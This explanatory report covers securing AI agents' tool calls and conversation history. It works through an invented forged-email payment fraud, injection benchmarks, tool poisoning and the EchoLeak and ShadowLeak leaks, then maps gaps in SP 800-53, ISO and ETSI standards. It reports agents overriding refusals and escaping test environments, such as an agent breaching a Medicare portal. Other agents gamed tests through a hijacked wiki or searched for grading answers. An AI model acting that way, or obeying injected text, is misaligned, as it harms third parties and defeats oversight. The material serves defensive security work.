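# Cybersecurity standards for AI agents: tool calls and conversational integrity

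## What has to be secured when an AI agent uses outside services?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out with tools until a task ends. A tool is any function or outside service the program can reach, such as a mailbox, a database or a payments system. The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. But most uses of the term include a model that produces text and a program that acts on it.

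A conventional program sends the requests its programmer wrote, but an AI agent's requests depend on the text its model has just received. Customers, suppliers, strangers and other programs can all write some of that text, so securing an agent means protecting both the requests it sends to outside services and the conversation that produced them. Security engineers have decades of experience protecting requests, but much less protecting conversations of this kind.

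### The agent loop

In an invented example, a clerk asks a company's accounts-payable agent to pay a supplier's invoice, number 4471, for €1,840. The request starts a loop. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from six companies, describes this loop in six steps.

When the request arrives, the program assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives for one step. It can include the company's standing instructions, the clerk's request, descriptions of the available tools, earlier turns of the conversation, and any documents and tool results from the task so far. The program sends this context to the model. If the next step needs a tool, the model's output contains a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and gives its arguments. The program sends the call to the service, adds the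 result to the context, and sends the updated context to the model. This loop ends when the model's output contains a final answer and no tool call, or when the program's rules stop it.

A model can only request a tool call. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the application extracts the arguments from the model's response, runs the operation with its own code and returns the output. However, Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search, on its own servers. Several searches may then finish before the application receives any response, so a check in the application would come too late to stop them.

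For invoice 4471, the loop runs four times. On the first pass, the model writes a call that fetches the invoice, which shows the amount and the supplier's bank account, ending in 0932. On the second, it writes a call that searches the mailbox for correspondence about the invoice. The search finds an email, written by a thief in the supplier's name, that announces a change of bank and asks for payment to an account ending in 7716. On the third pass, the model writes a call to the payments service with the new account number. The program sends that call with a valid access token, a credential the service uses to check what its holder may do and for how long. The service makes the payment, and on the fourth pass the model reports to the clerk that the invoice is settled.

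### One tool call and its result

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol. The project reports that its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month by July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The example below shows roughly how the fraudulent payment would look in the format specified in MCP's *Tools* (2026). The tool and its fields are invented, and the example omits some required information about the protocol version and the calling program.

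```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_payment",
    "arguments": {
      "invoice": "4471",
      "amount": "1840.00",
      "currency": "EUR",
      "payee_account": "NL00EXMP0000007716"
    }
  }
}
```

The first line identifies the message format, JSON-RPC, a general convention for calling a function on another machine. The `id` lets the program match the answer to the request. The model generated everything under `arguments`. The request does not record where the model got the account number, so a payments service that receives only this message cannot find out.

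The service publishes a schema for each tool, which is a machine-readable description of the arguments the tool expects. Checking a call against the schema can confirm that the account number is text and that no required field is missing, but not that the account belongs to the supplier.

The program attaches the access token in a header of the web request, so the token does not appear in the message body either. Since the revision of 28 July 2026, MCP requests sent over the web also carry the method and the tool's name in headers. A gateway, a server through which a company routes its traffic, can therefore allow or refuse a call without opening the body. But a rule that checks only the name `create_payment` will treat this payment the same as a legitimate one.

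The service answers:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      {
        "type": "text",
        "text": "Paid EUR 1840.00 to account ending 7716."
      }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

The text in a tool's result goes into the model's next context, so whoever controls a service's output controls part of what the model receives. A compromised tool can therefore feed the model malicious instructions as well as run malicious code, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Error messages can enter the context too. The MCP specification recommends that programs pass a tool's execution errors back to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. The operator of the outside service also writes the tool descriptions, which can reach the model before it makes any calls.

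### Who keeps the conversation

The model has no memory of the previous pass. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default, so the application sends the full conversation history with each request. On the agent's fourth pass, the program resends the clerk's request, the invoice, the forged email and the payment result, along with the calls the model wrote in between.

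The stored history is the model's only record of earlier exchanges, and anyone who can edit the store can change that record. According to Anthropic's documentation, earlier assistant messages need not have come from the model. Developers may write them, for instance to show the model a sample answer. An intruder with access to the company's database could likewise insert a message in which the agent reports having confirmed the new bank account by telephone, and a plain text message would carry no sign of its origin.

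Providers can also store the history. OpenAI lets an application refer to a saved conversation by an identifier or chain each new request to the previous response. It keeps responses for 30 days by default, but that limit doesn't apply to saved conversations. In early December 2026, Anthropic had a version in beta in which a thread expires five minutes after its last request. These services change where the record is stored, but they don't give the model a memory. OpenAI still bills the earlier text in a chain as input to each new response. A company that uses these services has one fewer store to secure, but it depends on the provider's copy and on its own program supplying the right identifier.

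MCP moved in the same direction in July 2026, when its maintainers removed sessions from the protocol. A service that must remember something between calls, such as a half-finished payment, now returns an identifier, which the model copies into the next call. Information that used to sit in the connection now passes through the conversation, where stray or malicious text can affect it. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore advises services that authenticate their callers not to treat the identifier as proof of permission, and to check on every call whether the caller may use it.

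### Instructions and data in one stream

An application may label parts of the context as the company's instructions, the user's request or a tool's result, but the model receives all of it, labels included, as a single sequence of text. Developers train models to tend to give some labels more weight than others, but no mechanism forces a model to treat an email only as information.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compared prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately so that it never runs the data as a command. A language model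 has no such separation between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far. He concluded that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy of the kind SQL injection has.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the text into the system. In indirect prompt injection, the text arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, and the attacker may have no access to the system. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. The joint guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, describes phishing emails with instructions that lead a mail-reading agent to download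 malware.

The email about invoice 4471 is a mild example. It contains a false statement about a bank account and a polite request, as fraudulent letters did when only human clerks read them. It doesn't need hidden text or a command to ignore earlier instructions, so a filter that searches for suspicious phrases would probably let it through.

### A valid token in the service of a thief

The payments service checks who or what is making a call (authentication) and whether that party may do what it requests (authorisation). According to Kasselman and colleagues, an agent presents credentials, the service verifies them, and the service then determines whether that agent may use the tool. When the agent acts for a person, that person has to delegate authority to it, and the service should take the person into account in its decision.

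In the invoice case both answers are correct, because the token is genuine and the company did authorise its agent to pay suppliers. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues also forbids giving the model access to credentials, so that injected text cannot make the model reveal them. The company's program followed that rule too, keeping the token from the model and attaching it only when sending the call, but the thief didn't need to steal the token because the agent used it for him.

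Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. It has legitimate permissions, and someone who lacks them tricks it into using them on their behalf. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, in which Hardy describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at a commercial computing company. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

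Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and that of the user who ran it, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. His remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and also grants the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, but a user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

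The accounts-payable agent fits the diagnosis closely. The company gives it the power to pay, but a stranger supplies the account number, and the resulting call carries only the company's authority. The remedy is harder to apply to an agent, because a compiler's programmer can specify which authority goes with which file, whereas a model receives the clerk's request and the thief's email in one sequence and produces one call from both. David C therefore calls a language model "inherently confusable" and argues that designers should limit what it can do when it is confused. That description applies to the model, but the program around it is ordinary software that can keep a separate record of which text came from whom.

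### The call and the conversation

Securing the call means ensuring that, when the service receives the request, the credential is genuine, the agent has permission for the action, and nobody has altered the message on the way. Conversational integrity, as a working definition, means that each part of the context came from the source the program attributes it to, and that nobody has altered, removed or reordered any part without authority.

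An attacker can compromise the tool call or the conversation without compromising the other. The forged email corrupts only the conversation, because the history attributes a thief's message to the supplier. If the thief instead steals the access token and contacts the payments service directly, the call is fraudulent and there is no conversation to corrupt. An insider might also open the stored history between two passes and change 0932 to 7716 in the invoice record. The model would then faithfully copy the account number from what looks like the company's own accounting system, and there would be no hostile email to find afterwards.

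An intact conversation, in which every message is correctly attributed, does not guarantee a correct payment. If the program had accurately labelled the email as an unverified message from outside the company, the model might still have put the thief's account number into the call. The label matters because other software can act on it. For example, the company could forbid payments to account numbers found only in unverified mail, but a program can apply that rule only if it has a trustworthy record of where the number came from. Security engineers call such a record provenance.

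### Laws, standards and other documents

Several kinds of document prescribe how to secure such systems, and they differ greatly in force.

| Kind of document | Who issues it | What force it has |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature, or a regulator using powers that a legislature gave it | Binds everyone within its scope; authorities and courts can impose penalties |
| Formal standard | A recognised standards body such as ISO or ETSI, through its own approval procedure | Voluntary, unless a law or a contract requires it |
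| Official guidance | A government agency | Advice, though a government may make it compulsory for its own departments |
| Internet-Draft | Anyone who submits a text to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards | None; it lapses after six months at most |
| Industry specification | A company, a consortium or an open-source project | No legal force of its own; products that depart from it may fail to work with others |
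| Certification | An assessor, after examining a product or an organisation | Evidence of conformity with a named standard, within a stated scope and period |

The European Union's AI Act is a law, and ISO/IEC 27001, on information security management, is a formal standard. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is official guidance produced jointly by six agencies from five countries. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May 2026. MCP is an industry specification, no matter how many companies adopt it.

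The text by Kasselman and colleagues is an Internet-Draft. They published the third revision on 6 July 2026 with "Informational" as its intended status, a class of IETF publication that does not set an internet standard. By 9 September 2026, an IETF working group had adopted the work, and a new draft under the group's own name had replaced their version. Adoption means that the group has agreed to develop the text, not that the IETF has approved it.

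Internet-Drafts and industry specifications often use a capitalized MUST to state what a program has to do to conform to the document, but the word doesn't oblige anyone to conform. A formal standard works in much the same way until a statute, a regulator or a customer's contract refers to it. Some documents are binding only on certain readers. US rules require federal agencies to apply SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the standards institute NIST, but a private company is generally free to ignore it. A control here is a single safeguard that a standard requires and an assessor can check.

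Certification adds an outside examination, and its value depends on what the assessor examined. ISO writes standards but leaves certification to separate bodies. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate means that one of these bodies found that a company's management of information security met the standard within a defined scope. If the accounts-payable agent is outside that scope, the certificate gives no evidence about how it handles a forged email.

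## How do agents that use tools fail in tests and in deployment?

Researchers test how an agent handles something like the forged email about invoice 4471 by planting hostile text where a test agent will read it and counting how often the agent follows the instructions in it. Flaws reported by security researchers and incidents disclosed by companies or governments provide other evidence, from agents in use.

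### NIST's hijacking test

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an early official measurement of agent hijacking in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025 and updated it that December. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" to mean indirect prompt injection that leads an agent to take harmful actions.

CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task and encounters an injected task in its data. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injected task. In the Slack setting, for example, a user asks for a summary of a colleague's article, and one of the injected tasks is to post every channel's messages to an outside website. CAISI added its own injected tasks, including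 running a program from an untrusted address and sending personalised phishing emails.

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at resisting such attacks in AgentDojo's own results. They wrote new attacks for this model using a random part of the workspace tasks, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest attack that came with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. Both figures are for the same model, so the gap comes from the attackers' extra work. The new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings, although the team had written them for the workspace.

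CAISI then tested five injected tasks separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but results varied widely by task. Attacks that made the agent run a malicious script often worked, while the large data theft seldom did. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80%. Because a model's output varies from run to run, an attacker who can easily retry is more likely to succeed than the single-attempt rate suggests.

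### Injection rates in 2026

That model is two years old, and its rates are a poor guide to current products. The newer tests cover more models and many more attempts, but they measure success differently.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the UK institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which harmful action they had to bring about, and could revise their text after seeing the agent's response.

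In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent performed the harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer, so the published rates are lower than the rates of hijacking. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those. The harmful actions were also close to the agent's real work, as paying the wrong supplier would be for an accounts-payable agent. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents that called ordinary tools and 2.5% of attempts against coding agents.

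An agent can resist nearly every attack attempt and still be vulnerable in many scenarios. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, yet participants found at least one working attack in 13 of its 37 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, whereas attacks that had succeeded only against weak models rarely worked on strong ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights the same asymmetry. If a company moves its agent to a cheaper model, attacks written for the stronger model will probably still work. Text imitating earlier user and assistant messages was among the three kinds of attack that transferred best.

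Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, reports results on a later Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. The attacks are fixed texts, so nobody could adapt them to the model under test. The benchmark measures the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of tries. For Opus 5, it was 0.2% with one try and 2.0% within 15. For GPT 5.6 Sol, OpenAI's most capable model in that series, it was 3.1% and 20.0%. Among other companies' models, Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 tries, at 16.5%. Anthropic ran the comparison itself. It tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may include safeguards.

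A success rate per attempt can't simply be converted into a rate per attacker. If each attempt against GPT 5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, about 38% of attackers would succeed within 15 attempts. The measured rate was 20.0%, which suggests that successes cluster in certain scenarios while other scenarios resist repeated attempts.

The same system card reports tests with adaptive attackers. For coding and for computer use, in which the agent operates a screen with mouse and keyboard, Anthropic used Shade, an attack tool from Gray Swan that improves through feedback. Professional testers supplied the browser attacks. The table gives the results for Opus 5 with extended thinking, in which the model writes out reasoning before it answers.

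| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The safeguards are separate programs. One inspects tool results before the model acts on them, and in the browser test a second could block dangerous tool calls. In the coding test, Shade had practised on the same scenarios only with earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 might do better.

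Progress between models was large but uneven. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8, the previous model in the line, and 3.70% against Opus 5. But they succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5, which had done slightly better than Opus 5 in the coding test. VentureBeat reported a similar gap between settings for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, but when the model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts did. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with safeguards. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that reads its mail will fail at the same rate as a coding agent.

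The zero in the browser test prompted The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is a strong result, but by the usual statistical rule, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%, even if real attacks resemble the ones in the test. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Anthropic was still setting up a live bounty, in which outsiders would attack Opus 5 directly for rewards. Developers of open models have also adopted such outside tests. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) includes Gray Swan's injection arena and a public bounty among its third-party evaluations before release.

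Access control assumes that a request from an authenticated and authorised program reflects what the program's owner wants, and all these attacks break that assumption. The hijacked agent is a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, like the accounts-payable agent that paid the thief.

### Tools that are hostile before the first call

An agent can also fail before it calls any tool, because the tool descriptions are already in its context. Tool poisoning usually means placing malicious instructions in one of these descriptions. For example, a poisoned description of a currency converter could affect how the agent fills in a payment, even if the agent never calls the converter.

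*MCPTox* (2025) tested attacks that use poisoned tool descriptions, with tools from 45 real MCP servers, the programs that offer tools through the protocol. In the worst case more than 72% of attacks succeeded, and every model refused fewer than 3% of them. Refusals may be rare because developers train models to refuse requests that look harmful, while a poisoned description may ask for an operation that looks routine, such as reading a file. The study dates from August 2025, and newer models may well do better.

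Some writers use the term more broadly. *ETDI* (2025) applies it to a malicious tool that impersonates a trusted one by copying its name, description and even its supplier's name. In mid-2025, MCP had no built-in way for an agent's program to verify a tool's origin cryptographically. *MCPXKIT* (2025) describes a related problem, the "rug pull", in which a tool changes after the user has approved it.

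Companies often install a tool's connector as a software package on their own machines. If an attacker takes over the account that publishes the package, the next routine update can deliver new code along with a new tool description. The code then runs with the connector's permissions, whatever the model does. Delivering code this way is an ordinary software supply-chain attack, and security teams have practices for it, such as installing only a specified version and checking its digital signature.

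A tool's description is a harder case. Approval procedures for software generally assume that someone examines a component once, that it doesn't change afterward, and that its documentation is harmless text for people to read. A rug pull breaks the second assumption by changing the tool after approval, and tool poisoning breaks the third by putting malicious instructions for the agent in the description. A signature can prove who published a description and that nobody has altered it since, which helps against impersonation but not against a dishonest publisher.

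### EchoLeak and other leaks through a trusted assistant

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a vulnerability that the company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to an organisation's mail and documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the attack. An attacker outside the organisation sent an email to someone in it. When Copilot later retrieved that email, it followed instructions in the text, collected other data it could reach, and put the data into a request that the attacker could observe. The victim didn't have to click on anything.

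The exposed material was whatever internal content Copilot could retrieve for that user. Two assumptions about trust failed: that retrieved text is only something to read, not instructions to follow, and that outgoing requests from a trusted service don't carry confidential data to outsiders. Standards often treat the boundary between inside and outside as a place on the network, but here the outsider's text and the company's secrets were in the same context.

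Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service, so customers did not need to install an update. It reported no known exploitation of customers. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both records describe an information leak that an attacker could cause over a network without any privileges.

*EchoLeak* (2025) calls the case, in its subtitle, the first real-world zero-click prompt injection exploit in a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar flaw in the same Copilot product, discovered in February 2024. A phishing email led the assistant to gather data from the inbox and place it in a link, but the user still had to click the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and within a year researchers had a version of the attack that needed no click.

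Researchers found a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it had access to a Gmail account. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and had fixed the flaw by early August. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software would not necessarily have recorded anything. Many security programmes assume that a company can see data leaving through its own equipment. Reports of no known exploitation are also less reassuring, because the people best placed to notice an attack may have had no record to examine.

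### Break-ins without an attacker

On 18 June 2026, a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked a request from an OpenAI agent that was researching public medical spending. The agent got around the restriction and reached non-public files. No public statement mentions an outside attacker or an injected instruction. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the research was part of an internal evaluation of the model's capabilities, and that the agent apparently also wrote files to an internal server.

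The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that a review had found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. The portal was an old system, and the government has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected one.

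The case is still awkward for access control, because standards sort callers into legitimate users, who stop when a system refuses them, and intruders, who intend to get in. This agent began as a legitimate user with a harmless question and became an intruder after the refusal. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said it "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Systems therefore have to enforce refusals technically, because even a caller with a good purpose may not stop when refused. A person might also have been able to get past the portal's restriction, but a person looking up spending figures would probably have given up.

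Incident reporting failed as well. According to TechRadar, OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August but didn't notify the agency in charge until 10 September, 84 days after the breach, when it emailed a mailbox for vulnerability reports. Albanese says investigators will also examine why the government's own systems missed the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Incident procedures usually assume that the victim will notice an intrusion or that whoever knows of it will report it quickly, and neither happened in this case.

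In other cases, test environments failed to keep agents away from other people's systems. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review it started after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Those agents had escaped a testing environment, CTech reported. Earlier in the year, according to Reuters, a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to cheat in tests. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* puts the number of edits at over 15,000. Because wikis invite contributions, checking each edit separately might have found little wrong with most of them. The harm came from the total number of edits, which a rule about single requests does not cover.

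Anthropic also disclosed that its monitoring of internal use had caught Opus 5 trying to get around network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. An early version of the model guessed passwords after an accidental logout. Security designers end a session so that its holder must prove their identity again, and they don't expect a company's own software to try to break through that check. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, states that Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a security test in May 2026, but it quotes no statement from Google.

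A milder form of the behaviour appears in laboratory tests. Reflection AI found that its Beam model, during a DNA design test, searched its isolated environment for files that might contain the grading rules or expected answers. Beam had permission to use that environment, and the searches found nothing useful. But such a search is no longer harmless if the environment contains something the agent should not reach.

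### From test rates to real risk

A test rate is the share of a known number of attacks that succeed. The number of hostile texts that agents read in deployment is generally unknown, so nobody can convert the 2.0% for Opus 5 into an expected number of incidents. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, since real attackers seldom see the conversation or know which tool call to target. The bound does not cover attacks that develop over several exchanges. A low rate does not necessarily mean a small risk, because agents may read thousands of outside texts a day. An attacker who sent a thousand messages, each with a 0.2% chance of working, could expect two to succeed.

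Test rates are better for comparing models under the same attacks, or an agent with and without a safeguard. Even then, the ranking applies only to the tested settings, as the browser results for Mythos 5 show.

Disclosed incidents show that a failure can happen outside a laboratory and which assumption proved wrong. They can't show how often it happens, because each became public for different reasons. Security researchers found EchoLeak through a deliberate search. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only when it reviewed its agents' past activity. Journalists made the wiki takeover public, and OpenAI confirmed it only after Reuters had reported it, although employees had known for weeks (Fortune, 2026). A company that keeps poor records of its agents, or doesn't disclose what those records contain, will appear to have had fewer incidents than one that investigates and discloses.

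OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that the industry has no clear standard for reporting unintended behaviour during training, evaluation and deployment, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Engadget reported that the company was working on its own disclosure framework at the time.

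## What do existing cybersecurity standards cover, and what do they omit?

Existing security standards describe in some detail how to protect the requests an agent sends to outside services. They cover the conversation that leads to those requests in much less detail, and that coverage often depends on how an assessor interprets a general clause.

### Invoice 4471 under SP 800-53

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) groups its controls into families such as access control (AC) and audit (AU). Each control is a short statement, often with a blank for the organisation to fill in, and many have optional numbered enhancements. Revision 5 was published in 2020, before language-model agents were widely used.

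Seven of the controls apply directly to the invoice example, in which the agent sent €1,840 to a thief's account. The table summarizes each requirement and lists what an assessor could find.

| Control | Requirement in brief | What an assessor could find |
|---|---|---|
| Access enforcement (AC-3) | The system enforces the permissions that the organisation has approved | The token permits `create_payment`, and the company approved that permission |
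| Least privilege (AC-6) | Users, and programs acting for them, have only the access that their assigned tasks need | The agent can read invoices, search the mailbox and pay suppliers, and its job needs all of that access |
| Service identification and authentication (IA-9) | Listed services and applications prove their identity before communication starts | The agent's program presents a genuine credential |
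| Transmission confidentiality and integrity (SC-8) | The system protects data in transit against disclosure, alteration or both | The account number arrives exactly as the agent sent it |
| Information input validation (SI-10) | The system checks the validity of the inputs that the organisation lists | The account number has the right format |
| Content of audit records (AU-3) | Records show what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome, and who or what was involved | The payment has a complete record |
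| Non-repudiation (AU-10) | The system keeps evidence that a person, or a program acting for one, performed certain actions | A signed request proves that the agent ordered the payment |

An assessor could pass all seven controls even though the thief has the money. The controls cover the agent's program, credential, message and records of its actions, all of which were in order.

The company could have applied some of these controls more strictly. Under least privilege (AC-6), for example, it could have let the agent pay only accounts already in its supplier records, and the payments service would have refused the account ending in 7716. But AC-6 does not specify how narrow a permission must be. Because suppliers change banks, a company can argue that its agent needs to pay new accounts, and the broader permission would then satisfy the control. NIST also lists dual authorisation (AC-3(2))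 as an enhancement. It would have required two people to approve the payment, and one of them might have telephoned the supplier.

An eighth control, information flow enforcement (AC-4), comes closest to the rule that an agent must not pay an account number found only in unverified mail. It restricts where information may travel within and between systems, and its enhancements include decisions based on labels attached to the data. Such labels work well when a program copies a file and its label together. But when an agent's model reads a labelled email, it generates the account number as new text, so the label is lost unless the surrounding program tracks it.

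The gap is easy to see in the logs. The following record, invented for the example, contains everything that AU-3 requires:

```json
{
  "event": "create_payment",
  "time": "2026-11-16T10:42:07Z",
  "system": "payments-service",
  "source": "accounts-payable-agent",
  "on_behalf_of": "clerk-17",
  "object": "EUR 1840.00 to account ending 7716",
  "outcome": "success"
}
```

An investigator could learn from the audit record who paid whom and when, but not that the account number came from an email. Under AU-3(1), an enhancement that covers additional information, the company could also record which message each argument came from. Otherwise the investigator has to search the conversation history, if the company kept it.

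Non-repudiation may even work against the victim, because the signed request is good evidence that the company's own agent ordered the payment, which would make the transaction harder to dispute. One enhancement to AU-10 binds a producer's identity to the information it produced. Applying it to incoming mail would require the company to establish who really wrote the message about the new bank account.

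SC-8 protects data only in transit. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, a guide to securing AI components, likewise uses "data integrity" to mean that messages are not altered in transit. An insider who changes 0932 to 7716 in the stored conversation does not alter a message in transit. Another control, SI-7, requires organisations to use tools that detect unauthorised changes to the software and information they specify. The company could include its conversation store, but SI-7 does not require it to.

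### What an ISO certificate covers

A company might answer a customer's questions about its agent with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The standard, last revised in 2022, sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to find and address its security risks. The organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls and records its choices in a "statement of applicability", where it must also justify leaving out any of the 93 controls in the standard's annex. It then audits itself, and its management reviews the results.

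ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same structure to AI. It adds an assessment of how an AI system could affect people and society, and its annex includes a control for logging events while the system is in use.

The auditor checks that the management system exists and works, mainly by reading documents, interviewing staff and examining samples. Neither standard requires the auditor to test the accounts-payable agent by sending it a forged email.

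Two certified companies can run the same agent with different protections, because each organisation decides how much risk it will accept. One might hold every change of bank details until a clerk has telephoned the supplier. The other might judge the likely loss from this kind of fraud to be small and accept the risk in writing. Both can keep their certificates, but a fraudulent email requesting such a change is much more likely to succeed at the second company.

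The certificate still has some value to a customer, since a company with a working management system is more likely to have considered the fraud. But the customer would need test results for the agent in its current configuration to learn how it behaves. A new model or tool can change the agent's behaviour between audits while the management system stays the same.

### ETSI's requirements for AI systems

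ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a formal standard written specifically for AI. ETSI, a European standards body, adopted it on 8 December 2025, and national bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it. Its 13 principles cover a system's life from design to disposal. Its provisions use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. None of them mentions agents or tool calls, but several apply to what agents do.

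The provision closest to tool use is 5.1.2-6. When an AI system interacts with other systems or data sources, developers and operators must ensure that its permissions on them are "only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". This explicitly applies least privilege to AI systems, so an assessor has less to interpret than with AC-6. Like AC-6, it fails in the invoice case, because the agent's function is to pay suppliers and it needs permission to do so.

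Two provisions could apply to the forged email. Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires "checks and sanitisation" of data and inputs, and ETSI defines sanitisation to include removing malicious content. But this duty applies "when designing the model" and when developers revise it, so it doesn't clearly cover an email that arrives months after release. Provision 5.1.2-2 applies more clearly. It requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks, but doesn't define how much resistance is enough. The standard defines these attacks as specially crafted inputs that make a model produce errors or unintended outcomes.

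The introduction to the standard lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software, but no provision mentions it. The examples in the provision on threat modelling are data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and two attacks that reveal what that data contained.

Provision 5.4.2-1 requires operators to log "system and user actions" so that they can investigate incidents and show compliance. A tool call is a system action, but unlike AU-3, the provision doesn't list what a log record must contain. Provision 5.2.4-3 recommends that developers log changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives.

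It is less clear whether the ETSI standard covers the stored conversation. Provision 5.1.2-3 requires an audit trail covering the "models, datasets and prompts incorporated into the system". ETSI defines a prompt broadly enough to include context for the desired output, so an assessor could count the conversation history. But "incorporated into the system" suggests text that the developer supplied, so another assessor could exclude the history.

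### NIST's taxonomy and draft profile

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) provides a vocabulary for attacks on AI. The latest edition, from March 2025, classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It includes indirect prompt injection and describes known mitigations. It sets no requirements for tools, inputs or logs, so a company cannot comply with it or violate it.

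It has practical effect through the documents that adopt its terms, and they don't all use the same edition. ETSI's standard refers to the 2023 edition. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* says that NIST's project to adapt SP 800-53 to AI will draw on the 2025 edition.

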